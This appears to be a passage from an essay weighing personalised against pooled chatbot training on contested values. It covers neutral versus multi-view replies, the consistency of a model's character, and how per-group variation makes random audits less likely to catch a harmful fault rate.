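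Gârbacea also argues that pooled training carries the opposite risk, citing research in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions increased by nearly 70% after heavy use of language models. If that result holds up, it would be a real drawback of neutral chatbots. But the result concerns the effect of using the models, and their neutrality could have come from a company's written policy just as well as from pooled ratings.

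A reply that sets out several views seems the better default for contested values. The model can argue one side when a user asks for that, which doesn't require guessing the user's politics. It can still personalise the length and vocabulary of the reply. Replies that set out several views take longer to read, however, and they can be as bland as the both-sides answers Mill would have faulted unless the model gives each side's strongest argument.

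Variation also makes a model's character less consistent. A user who gets an argument for car-free streets on Monday and one against them on Tuesday may reasonably wonder whether either is sincere. Telling the user that the reply presents one of several common views would help. Gârbacea replies that personalisation can vary style and emphasis while keeping standards of accuracy and safety fixed.

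Even within those bounds, variation makes a system harder to check. Suppose one group's model handles 5% of conversations and gives harmful advice in 1% of them. A random audit of 1,000 conversations from the whole system would miss the problem about 61% of the time. If a single model for everyone had the same fault rate, the same audit would almost certainly catch it. The developer can instead audit 1,000 conversations from each group's model, but the amount of testing then grows with the number of groups.
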